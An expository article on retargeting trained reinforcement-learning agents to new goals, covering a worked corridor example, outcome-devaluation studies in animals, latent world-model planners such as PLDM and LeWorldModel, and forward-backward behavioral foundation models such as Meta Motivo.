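# Goal-independent world models and retargeting trained agents to new preferences

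## What it takes to change an agent's goal without retraining it

Retargeting means making a trained agent pursue a different goal while most of what it learned stays fixed. An agent here is any program or robot that observes its situation, acts, and observes the result. Whether retargeting works depends on how the agent stores what it has learned. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what happens next from the present state and an action. A world model built and stored without reference to any particular reward is goal-independent, and can in principle serve many goals. Other agents store only conclusions specific to the goal they were trained on. To pursue a new goal, they need further training on fresh experience or on experience that a model simulates.

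The difference matters to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People can specify a goal wrongly and notice only after training. If an agent stores its knowledge separately from its goal, its operators could correct the goal without retraining the agent.

### States, rewards and values

Most work on the question uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) describe the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. It has a set of *states*, which describe the agent's possible situations, and a set of *actions*. The *transition function* p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward function* r assigns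 a number to each state or outcome, and the agent should maximize the total. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward expected after taking that action in a given state and then following a given policy. When the policy is the best available and the outcomes are certain, Q-values obey a simple recursion:

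Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the largest Q-value available in the next state)

In a Markov decision process, only the reward function expresses a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from an environment with states, actions and a transition function, but no reward function or discount factor. It defines a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a fixed bound. In principle, then, changing the goal means replacing only the reward function. But a trained agent may not store these components separately, and a small example shows what happens when it doesn't.

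### A corridor of five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can move one cell left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Moving right from cell 4 earns the reward at once, so its Q-value is 1. From cell 3 the reward comes one step later, so moving right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Multiplying by 0.9 for each further step gives 0.81 for cell 2 and 0.729 for cell 1. Moving left delays the reward. From cell 3 it puts the agent in cell 2, where the best move is worth 0.81, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An agent that has learned these Q-values needs nothing else to act well, because it can take the action with the larger value in each cell, which is always "right".

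Suppose the reward moves from cell 5 to cell 1, so that entering cell 1 earns 1 and ends the run, and cell 5 becomes an ordinary cell. In cell 3 the stored numbers are still 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, so the agent walks right, away from the reward. Editing one entry can't fix this, because the 0.9 is stored without any record that it came from a reward in cell 5.

The agent can only correct its values by acting. Suppose it overwrites each value with what it has just experienced. Its next visit to cell 5 earns nothing, which sets the value of moving right from cell 4 to zero and changes no other value. Once back in cell 4, it turns left to cell 3, where the stored value of moving right is still 0.9, so it heads right again. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) reports this behaviour in simulation. After the experimenters switched the reward, agents working from stored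 values kept returning to the old location for many episodes, which made them much less likely to find the new one.

An agent that also holds the transition table can work out the new values without taking a step in the corridor. The table has ten lines, none of which includes a reward. One line, for example, records that moving left from cell 3 leads to cell 2. Given the new reward, the agent looks up which move leads into cell 1 and gives that move, left from cell 2, the value 1. It then works backwards and assigns moving left a value of 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 4, and 0.729 in cell 5.

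| Cell | Stored value, left | Stored value, right | Recomputed value, left | Recomputed value, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |

The example assumes that someone tells the agent where the reward has moved. An agent that has to find the new reward itself must still explore, no matter what tables it has stored.

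### Model-free and model-based agents

Researchers call an agent model-free if it acts from stored values or a stored policy, and model-based if it works out its actions from a world model. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes model-free methods as caching responses learned from past experience, and model-based methods as simulating possible futures when the agent has to choose.

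In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan compared caching with tree search, in which an agent chains short-term predictions together through a branching set of possible futures. Tree search is more flexible, but a deep search takes memory and time, and in their account inaccuracy accumulates with every step. Cached values are quick to look up, but they are "divorced from the outcomes themselves" and so do not change when an outcome gains or loses value. One compromise is to store, for a given policy, the discounted tally of states that the policy will visit (its successor measure). The agent can then value that policy under any new reward by multiplying and adding.

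"Without retraining" can therefore cover different amounts of work. Di Ventura and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning, which adjusts the agent's parameters, from planning, which leaves them unchanged and constructs new behaviour by reasoning over state transitions. They contrast both with zero-shot reinforcement learning, which trains the agent without a fixed reward so that a good policy for a new reward is available at once. In the strictest form of zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent obtains that policy in a single operation, and the computation required does not grow with the number of behaviours it has stored. Fine-tuning on the new goal is relearning, while planning and zero-shot extraction are forms of retargeting. The corridor agent with the table retargets by planning.

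### A changed goal and a changed world

The corridor agent adapted because only the reward moved. If the reward stayed in cell 5 but a fault reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and vice versa, its goal would still be correct but every line of its table would be wrong. It would plan a route to cell 5, issue the command "right" and end up against the wall at cell 1. Formally, a changed goal replaces only r, while a change to the world, such as this fault, replaces p.

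An agent can adapt very well to new goals and poorly to changes in its environment. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) studied how agents that accept new reward functions without further training cope when walls and doors move or hidden factors such as the wind change. In one experiment, the agent had to reach a target in a grid whose doors changed position between episodes. When it was trained on a single layout, nearly all its internal policy codes gave the correct move from a given cell. When it was trained on a mixture of layouts, it averaged over the futures each would have produced, and the resulting policy was suboptimal for every layout, including those in the training data.

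To fix this, they added a network that reads a short record of movement, without rewards, and infers which version of the world the agent is in. The agents then earned up to twice the returns of the baselines. Adapting to a new world therefore required a separate component and a sample of experience from that world, in addition to the ability to take a new reward.

People show a milder version of the same asymmetry. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes an experiment, published by Momennejad and colleagues in 2017, in which participants learned two chains of states. One ran from state 1 through 3 to 5 and paid $10; the other ran from 2 through 4 to 6 and paid $1. Half the participants then saw the payments swap, while the other half saw the links swap, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Either change makes state 2 the better place to start.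 Participants adjusted to both changes to some extent, but significantly better to the swapped payments.

Not every change of goal is easy to adapt to. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes another condition in which only the rewards changed, but the new rewards required a different choice partway along the route. People did about as badly here as with swapped links. That fits an agent that stores forecasts of where its usual policy leads. Those forecasts remain useful under a new reward as long as the old choices are still good, but become outdated when the new reward requires different ones. An agent that replans from the transition table avoids this problem. A test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can adapt to new goals if its old choices happen to suit the new one.

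### The outcome devaluation test

Animal psychologists cannot look inside a rat for a transition table, so they devised a behavioural test. They train an animal to act for a reward, make that reward unattractive in a different setting, and then see whether the animal still acts. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the other food in the other group. In a final test where pressing produced no food, the rats averse to the lever food pressed less than the other group. Because the test provided no food, the rats could not learn from experience that pressing now produced something they disliked. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what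 they had learned about the food.

Psychologists call behaviour that passes this test goal-directed, and behaviour that continues regardless a habit. The amount of training can determine whether behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, one group spent two days and the other seven on a schedule that rewarded presses at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Before each test, the mice could drink freely for 45 minutes. On one day they were given the flavour they had worked for, and on another day the other flavour, to control for the effect of being full. They then had ten minutes with the lever, during which presses earned no reward.

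The briefly trained mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, but the overtrained mice pressed about equally on both days. The researchers also changed the effect of pressing, so that a drink arrived every 20 seconds by itself and each press restarted the wait. Briefly trained mice cut back, while overtrained mice went on pressing and received fewer drinks. In these animals, insensitivity to changes in the goal and in the world occurred together, unlike in the agents that Bobrin and colleagues studied.

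The most useful result for retargeting came from an experiment on 39 mice. In some of them, the team could temporarily silence the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habit. The others were controls, which the team had also counted among the 27. Silencing the region made overtrained mice sensitive to the value of the drink again. Long training had apparently shifted control to a process that didn't use what the mice had learned about lever and flavour, without erasing that knowledge. It seems an agent can have the knowledge needed for a new goal without acting on it.

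The test can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) ran a version with 107 students, using money instead of food and turning one of two outcomes from a gain into a loss. Three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day did. Habit-like responses were more common where the devaluation had been less effective and among participants who had misunderstood the instructions. Some people who seem to act out of habit are therefore still pursuing an outcome they value. The same uncertainty applies to an artificial agent that keeps behaving as before when given a new goal. It may lack the means to pursue that goal, or the goal may never have reached the part that selects actions.

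### Four questions for each case

The agents in the following sections differ from one another far more than the two corridor walkers do, so the same four questions apply to each. The answers here are for the corridor agent with the transition table.

1. What stays fixed? The table of ten transitions.
2. How does someone state the new goal? As a reward for entering each cell.
3. What must the agent recompute or relearn? It recomputes the Q-values, by working backwards from the reward, and relearns nothing.
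4. Which goals remain out of reach? Any goal that the cells do not describe. The table records position only, so it has no place for a reward for moving quietly, or for reaching cell 1 only after a visit to cell 5.

The fourth answer is usually the hardest to establish, because it can't be determined from the format in which an agent accepts goals. An agent may accept any reward function but still plan badly for most of them if its model is accurate only where the original reward required accuracy. Two world models can be value equivalent, meaning they give the same values for the rewards and policies considered, but differ in everything else.

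## A maze planner whose cost function is swapped

The corridor agent started with a complete table of transitions. An agent that sees its world through pictures has to learn the equivalent from data, and it can't store one line per state because it may never see the same picture twice. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, called PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), built from recordings of movement that contained no rewards. Its goal appears only in a cost function that the planner evaluates while the agent is acting, and people can replace this function without changing the world model.

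### Learning to predict without a reward

Each recording is a series of observations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the actions taken between them. PLDM learns from these with two neural networks. The *encoder* h turns an observation, here a top-down picture of a maze, into a list of numbers called a latent state. The *predictor* f takes a latent state and an action and computes the next latent state:

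ẑ₀ = h(s₀)

ẑₜ = f(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

During training, the predictor runs forward along a recording, with each output serving as its next input. The loss is the squared distance between each predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the real picture:

prediction loss = Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − h(sₜ)‖²

Yann LeCun proposed this design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, in 2022. It predicts latent states and never has to redraw the picture.

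If the encoder gives the same numbers for every picture, the predictor can repeat those numbers and the prediction loss falls to zero. Every state is then at distance zero from every goal, so a planner has no basis for choosing between actions. PLDM's loss has extra terms to prevent this failure, which is called collapse. Two of them penalise latent numbers that vary too little, either between recordings or over time. Another penalises correlations, so that the numbers don't all carry the same information. An inverse-dynamics term penalises errors made by a small network that predicts the action from two consecutive latent states.

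### Planning one step at a time

To send the agent somewhere, the user supplies an observation of the goal state, and the encoder turns it into a latent state h(s_g). The agent then repeats a loop:

1. The planner samples candidate action sequences, 500 of them in these experiments.
2. The predictor computes the latent states that each sequence would lead to.
3. The planner scores each sequence by adding up the distances between its predicted states and the goal: cost = Σₜ ‖h(s_g) − ẑₜ‖.
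4. It merges the samples into one plan, giving cheaper sequences more weight.
5. The agent carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Frequent replanning limits the harm from prediction errors, because every new plan starts from a real observation.

When the goal changes, the encoder and predictor stay fixed, so the agent relearns nothing. A new destination needs only a new picture, and a different kind of goal needs a different cost formula. The agent must recompute its plan, but it does that at every step anyway.

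### Where trained policies do better

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five other methods on 23 datasets from two navigation environments. Four of the five were goal-conditioned policies, which receive the goal as an input alongside the state. The fifth was HILP, a zero-shot method whose policy can move in any requested direction through a latent space. In the first environment, a wall with one door separates two rooms, and a dot has 200 steps to reach a random point in the other room.

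When trained on three million steps of good data, PLDM came last, reaching 79.6% of its goals, compared with 86.0% to 96.4% for the goal-conditioned policies and 100% for HILP. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on dynamics gains less from high-quality trajectories than a policy does.

PLDM compared better with the other methods when the data were poor. In one dataset, no recording passed through the door. The goal-conditioned policies' success rates fell to between 8.4% and 26.3%, while PLDM reached 34.4% of the goals and HILP still reached all of them. With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method. A policy can therefore do better than a goal-independent world model at reaching goals that were unknown during training, if the goals are all of one kind and the data are plentiful.

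### Reaching turned into avoiding

The chase test changed the kind of goal. Sobal and colleagues took the models trained on good data in the two-room environment, gave them no further training, and added a second agent that chased the first along the shortest path. The controlled agent had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away from the chaser for 100 steps, in an arena 64 pixels wide. The experimenters fed the chaser's state to PLDM in place of the goal and put a minus sign in front of the cost:

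reach: minimise Σₜ ‖h(s_g) − ẑₜ‖

avoid: minimise −Σₜ ‖h(s_chaser) − ẑₜ‖

The predictor works as before, and only the ranking of its predictions changes. Suppose three candidate sequences have summed distances of 4, 9 and 15. The first ranks highest if the goal is to reach the state, and the third ranks highest if the goal is to avoid it.

The four goal-conditioned policies could not be tested on evasion because they accept a state to reach but have no input for avoiding one. HILP could be tested because the experimenters could reverse the direction given to its policy. PLDM evaded the chaser better than HILP and was farther from it at the end of the episode. Performance on the original task was a poor guide to this result, since HILP had reached every goal there and PLDM about four in five.

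The difference probably arises because PLDM's planner compares hundreds of predicted escape routes at each step, while HILP's policy receives a single direction and follows it, even if it leads into a corner.

The test covers only a small range of possible new goals. Avoiding a state uses the same quantity as reaching it, the distance to that state, with the opposite sign. Sobal and colleagues did not try a goal that needs a different quantity, such as staying in one room or moving smoothly. The world model also leaves out the chaser. Each plan's cost assumes the chaser stands still, so the agent accounts for its movement only by replanning. That is enough against a chaser that heads straight for the agent, but probably not against one that cuts off exits.

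### Mazes absent from the training data

The second environment consists of mazes on four-by-four grids with randomly placed walls, where each action accelerates a point mass. The researchers recorded a million steps of random movement for each training set, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. They then tested how the agents handled a changed world by using 40 new layouts, with start and goal at least three cells apart.

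PLDM coped with the new mazes even after training on just five layouts, while the other methods failed. As the test mazes became less like the training ones, every method except PLDM got worse. In a control experiment with a single fixed maze, all six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time, so the other policies could learn a maze but could not transfer what they had learned to a new one.

Because the picture shows the walls, the predictor can learn once a rule that holds in every maze, such as "walls stop movement." A policy has to learn which way to turn, and moving one wall can change the correct turn many cells away. The agents that Bobrin and colleagues studied needed an extra network to infer a changed layout from a record of movement, whereas PLDM can read the layout from the picture. A change that the picture doesn't show, such as wind, would still make PLDM's predictions wrong.

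### From mazes to robot arms

Sobal and colleagues warned that results from simple navigation might not carry over to physical robots. Related systems use the same kind of planning loop and differ mostly in how they represent camera images. DINO-WM, which appeared in 2024 shortly before PLDM, uses DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on more than 100 million pictures. It trains only the predictor and keeps the encoder frozen, so the encoder can't collapse.

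V-JEPA 2-AC applied the approach to real robot arms. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the developers of V-JEPA 2-AC first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then added actions using less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, with no reward and no training on particular tasks. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports results averaged across arms in two laboratories. The arms always reached a target position. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. For pick-and-place, the planner followed a series of goal images on a fixed timetable, so people had already divided the task into stages.

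In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) went back to training the encoder and predictor together, and reduced the loss to two terms. One is the prediction error. The other pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, which a collapsed encoder cannot produce. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one GPU. In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) changed the predictor to compute the state after several actions directly, instead of one step at a time. They also compiled success rates on four simulated tasks: moving between rooms, positioning a two-jointed arm, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube.

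| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% | 79.5% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% | 84.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% | 85.8% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 90.5% |

Arm control kept improving through the autumn of 2026. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), whose world model represents a scene as separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of cases on a robot-arm benchmark, compared with 35.2% for a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1. On the placing task, it succeeded in 76.7% of cases, while the V-JEPA 2.1 planner never succeeded.

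Nearly all these systems take their goals as images. In the real-robot tests of *RoboJEPA* (2026), the planner receives one picture of the desired result, while the trained policies in the comparison receive a written instruction. An image goal is precise, but someone has to produce a picture of a situation that doesn't exist yet. A still picture also can't specify how fast the arm should move or which route it should take, so goals of that sort require a new cost formula.

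### Why good predictions can give bad plans

Most of these success rates were measured on goals about 25 steps away. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested more distant goals. In a medium-sized maze, LeWorldModel reached half the goals at 50 steps but 13% at 200. PLDM reached 3% at that distance, while a policy that simply imitated the recordings reached 51%.

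The planner treats a shorter latent distance to the goal as progress, which can be wrong even if every prediction is right. Suppose the agent stands against a wall, the goal is 4 pixels away on the other side, and the only door is 20 pixels along the wall. Suppose also that latent distance matches straight-line distance, and that the planner looks five steps ahead at 2 pixels per step. Walking towards the door for five steps would leave the agent about 11 pixels from the goal, so standing still scores better and the agent stays where it is.

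Sakib and colleagues measured how often this kind of error occurs. They linked recorded states into a graph in which neighbouring states are one short move apart. For a given state and goal, they picked two neighbours, one truly closer to the goal than the other, and checked whether latent distance ranked them correctly. In the medium maze it did so 99% of the time one move from the goal but only 59% of the time six moves away, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell as quickly with raw pixels as with V-JEPA 2 features, which suggests that the problem is comparing whole images, not a poorly trained encoder. This drop in accuracy farther from the goal may also have made the chase test easier for PLDM, since an escaping agent most needs accurate distances when the chaser is close.

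Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, eliminated prediction error by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. They scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped. In a separate test, a predictor 81 times larger was more accurate but did not extend the distance over which the planner could choose good actions.

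In tasks that involve objects, a further problem is that the robot arm fills more of the picture than the object it is supposed to move, so matching the goal image mostly means matching the arm. In nine simulated tasks, Sakib and colleagues found that shifting the hand by 5 centimetres raised the cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object off target. Even with perfect predictions, a planner using that cost solved none of 72 episodes. A linear readout could locate the object from the same latent features, so the cost function was making little use of information the features contained, much as the overtrained mice did not act on what they knew about the drink.

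### Repairs, and the goals they favour

The simplest repair is to give the planner closer targets. Alrasheed and colleagues took intermediate images, five steps apart, from an expert's run of the same episode, and success rose from 30% to 76%. Letting the planner look as far ahead as the goal, with the same amount of computation, gave 47%. Sakib and colleagues found targets without an expert by searching the model's own training recordings for a route and aiming at a point a few moves along it. With no retraining, this raised LeWorldModel from 13% to 85% on the 200-step maze goals, and from 5% to 71% on pushing a block towards a distant target. The method works only where the recordings cover the route and the model's local predictions are good. PLDM improved from 50% to 97% in the two-room environment but stayed at 4% in the medium maze, because it could not reliably reach even the nearby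 targets there.

Other repairs change what the model learns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, trained an extra network to estimate whether one latent state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. This raised success on a navigation task with a wall from 52.8% to 83.6%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked for what distinguishes models that plan well. Among models for the cube task, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.50 with prediction error and 0.81 with how well a probe could recover the action from two consecutive real latent states. Training LeWorldModel to make actions recoverable raised its success with the cube from 74% to 84%. PLDM's inverse-dynamics term had served much the same purpose, but LeWorldModel's simpler loss left it out.

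In *FIRM-WM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the latent state into two parts. One part holds task coordinates, such as positions and joint angles, and only this part enters the cost. The other holds what else the predictor needs, such as speed and contact. They also reset the simulator to recorded situations and tried alternative actions from each, because an ordinary recording shows the result of only one action per situation. Their model reached 99.0% on Two-Room, 92.7% on Reacher and 88.0% on Cube.

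The coordinates limit retargeting because someone has to label them during training, and so has to decide which features of the world a goal can refer to before anyone has chosen the goal. PLDM's cost function can compare any two pictures, but it counts every difference between them, relevant or not. FIRM-WM's cost function ignores irrelevant differences, but it also ignores any relevant ones that its designers left out of the coordinates. A goal about colour or speed would need a new cost function and perhaps new labels, even if the predictor tracks that feature well.

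### Paying at every step

Swapping the cost function avoids retraining. The chase test needed no new recordings and no change to PLDM's networks, while a policy trained only to reach states would have needed further training to learn to avoid them. However, PLDM takes longer to act. Sobal and colleagues timed it at 13.44 seconds for a 200-step episode, or about 67 milliseconds per step. One of the goal-conditioned policies took 0.12 seconds for the whole episode, less than a hundredth of the time.

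The computing time per step depends heavily on the size of the representation. When Li and colleagues timed one round of scoring on the block-pushing task, DINO-WM took 4.5 seconds for 512 candidate sequences, and LeWorldModel took 35 milliseconds for 1,024. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel finished a complete planning run in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Gao and Xu more than halved LeWorldModel's planning time with their direct predictions.

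Another way to save time is to search less. Alrasheed and colleagues had a trained policy propose eight action sequences at each step and used the world model, with nearby expert subgoals, to choose among them. Success rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%. But on tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because it can only choose from what the policy proposes. Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to copy the planner where speed matters. That would remove the search, but the policy would learn only the goals covered by the planner's examples and would need retraining for a new cost function.

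## A simulated humanoid that takes rewards as prompts

PLDM needs no retraining for a new goal, but its planner has to search at every step. Zero-shot reinforcement learning does the heavy computation before anyone chooses a goal, by training a large family of policies and a rule for picking one to suit a given reward. Researchers call the result a behavioral foundation model and the reward a prompt, by analogy with language models. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, a model of this kind for a simulated human body. It accepts a reward function, a target pose or a recorded movement and starts acting within seconds.

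### Scoring a policy by where it leads

The method rests on the successor measure, the discounted tally of states that a policy will visit. Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 2 and follows the policy "always go right". It enters cell 3 at once, cell 4 one step later and cell 5 one step after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tally is 1 for cell 3, 0.9 for cell 4 and 0.81 for cell 5. In general, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, the tally for a state s′ is

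M(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability of being in s′ after t + 1 steps)

No reward appears in this formula. The value of the action is the tally times the reward, summed over all states:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

A reward of 1 in cell 5 gives a Q-value of 0.81, as before. We can use the same tally to calculate the Q-value for any other reward. For example, if cell 4 is worth 2 and cell 5 is worth −1, the Q-value is 2 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99.

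Under the policy "always go right", a reward in cell 1 correctly scores zero because the agent never goes there, but that score doesn't give the agent a better policy. The agent could also score a single step left followed by "always go right". This helps in cell 2, where the step left enters cell 1, but not in cell 3, where the agent turns back before reaching cell 1 and both moves score zero. Di Ventura and colleagues describe one-step FB, a 2026 method that makes this kind of one-step improvement on whatever policy produced its data. It has worked well in experiments but isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

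### A policy for every task vector

The agent can do better by storing tallies for several policies and choosing the action that scores highest under any of them. Adding "always go left" to the corridor agent's store would give it the right move for a reward in cell 1. But the search takes longer with every policy added, and it fails if no stored policy suits the reward.

A body with many joints also has far too many states for a table. *Successor features* replace the states with a short list of d numbers φ(s), called features, and tally those. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, its value is the same weighted sum of the tallied features. The list of weights is the task vector z:

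r(s) = φ(s)·z

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The task vector also removes the need to search through stored policies. A single network can receive z alongside the state and learn the best behaviour for each z. During training, the program draws task vectors at random, so the agent practises on invented rewards. When the user has a real reward, they compute its z and pass it to the network.

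Methods of this kind differ mostly in how they obtain the features. HILP, which appeared in 2024 and competed with PLDM in the maze tests, learns features in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. Its invented rewards pay the agent for moving in the direction z:

r(s, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

Reversing z therefore reverses the goal, as in the chase test.

### Splitting the tally into two networks

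Meta Motivo uses forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in their modern form in 2021. The method learns the features and the tally together. A forward network F takes the current state, the action and the task vector, and a backward network B takes a possible future state. Each outputs d numbers, and their product approximates the tally:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

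Here ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. Substituting this into the formula for value gives

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·z_r

where z_r = Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′)

F does not depend on s′, so it moves outside the sum. The remaining sum, z_r, is an average of B weighted by reward, and it compresses the reward function into d numbers.

Training also requires the policy for z to always pick the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. If the user sets z to z_r, then F(s, a, z_r)·z_r is that policy's true value under the new reward, so the policy already picks the action with the highest value in every state. No change of action could improve it, so it is optimal for r.

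In practice the user takes n states from the training data, computes the reward of each, and averages:

z_r = (1/n) Σ r(sᵢ) B(sᵢ)

For a target pose g, the task vector is B(g), and for a recorded movement it is the average of B over the frames. Because the formula is linear, the task vector for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their task vectors. To change the goal, the user recomputes one average without retraining F, B or the policy network.

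F and B learn from a recursion. The tally from cell 2 equals 1 for cell 3, the next state, plus 0.9 times the tally from cell 3. The training loss measures how far the two networks are from satisfying this rule:

loss = E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(s⁺))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z)·B(s′)]

E is the average over recorded moves from s to s′, random task vectors z and unrelated states s⁺ from the data. The symbol a′ is the policy's next action, and the bars mark copies of the networks that stay frozen during each update. The squared term pulls the prediction for s⁺ towards the discounted prediction one step later. Predicting zero everywhere would make this term zero, but the last term lowers the loss when the prediction is high for the state that came next.

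### Why the humanoid needs examples of human movement

In theory, this method finds the best policy for every reward if d is large enough and the data cover every state. Those conditions are far from met for a humanoid. Meta Motivo's body has 23 powered segments, its state consists of 358 numbers, and each action consists of 69. Undirected exploration with such an unstable body rarely produces useful data. When d is limited, the loss also does little to favor useful policies over useless ones. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that forward-backward models then tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks of interest.

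To prevent this, they used 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing everyday activities. The clips contain body positions but no actions or rewards. Training uses them as follows:

1. The average of B over a clip gives the clip a task vector.
2. An extra network, the discriminator, receives a state and a task vector. It learns to distinguish states in the clip from states that the policy for that vector reaches in simulation.
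3. The policy earns an extra reward for states that the discriminator takes to be from the clip.

The policy then maximises F(s, a, z)·z + α Q_D(s, a, z), where Q_D is the expected total of the extra reward and α sets its weight. The program also draws task vectors from single states and at random, so that the agent practises more than the recorded movements.

The researchers also tested the design with parts removed. When the discriminator had no access to the task vector, the agent tracked recorded movements less well but did about as well on reward tasks. Removing the term F(s, a, z)·z made both worse. They also trained an unregularised model on all 30 million steps that a regularised agent had collected. It still performed much worse than that agent, so better data alone did not solve the problem.

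The extra reward favors human-like movement and shapes every policy, whatever the prompt, so a new reward function replaces only part of what the agent pursues.

### Prompting compared with training

The evaluation used 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 recorded movements that the model had not seen. For comparison, Tirinzoni and colleagues trained separate agents on individual tasks, using the TD3 algorithm for rewards and poses and PHC for tracking. ASE, an earlier method, can also take new goals without retraining. The larger version of Meta Motivo has 288 million parameters instead of 25 million.

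| Task | ASE | Meta Motivo | Larger Meta Motivo | Trained on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on rewards | 105.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 | 249.7 |
| Poses reached | 22% | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| New movements tracked | 40% | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Across the three categories, the smaller model averaged 73.4% of the performance of the best task-specific agents. It was weakest on target poses, reaching about half as many as TD3.

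Planning also achieved higher returns than Meta Motivo, but only when the planner used the simulator itself as a perfect model. This planner averaged 178.5 on the reward tasks, though it took at least 30 minutes to produce a ten-second episode. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, including 7 to compute rewards for the sampled states and 3 to find the task vector. A planner with a learned model did poorly on every type of task.

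Meta Motivo looks better to people than its lower returns suggest. Fifty evaluators watched it and TD3 attempt the same tasks, and judged that the two agents succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo's movement more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify posture, so Meta Motivo relies on what it learned from motion-capture clips. That training hurts its performance on tasks unlike the clips. Meta Motivo struggles with movements on the ground, and sometimes falls or stands in unnatural ways.

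### The same method on a physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained it in simulation, varying masses, friction and sensor noise to prepare the policy for differences between the simulated and real robot and floor. The policy also receives a short history of its own sensor readings and actions. Extra penalties discourage behaviour that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. An operator who changes the reward does not have to restate these penalties, but they are weighted terms in a sum, not hard limits.

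A single model made the real robot walk at requested speeds, sit, crouch, raise its arms and follow recorded dances. When the researchers combined a reward for walking backwards with one for raising the arms, the robot did both. After they dragged it to the floor, it stood up and returned to its target pose. These were demonstrations on selected tasks, so they don't establish how reliably the robot performs them.

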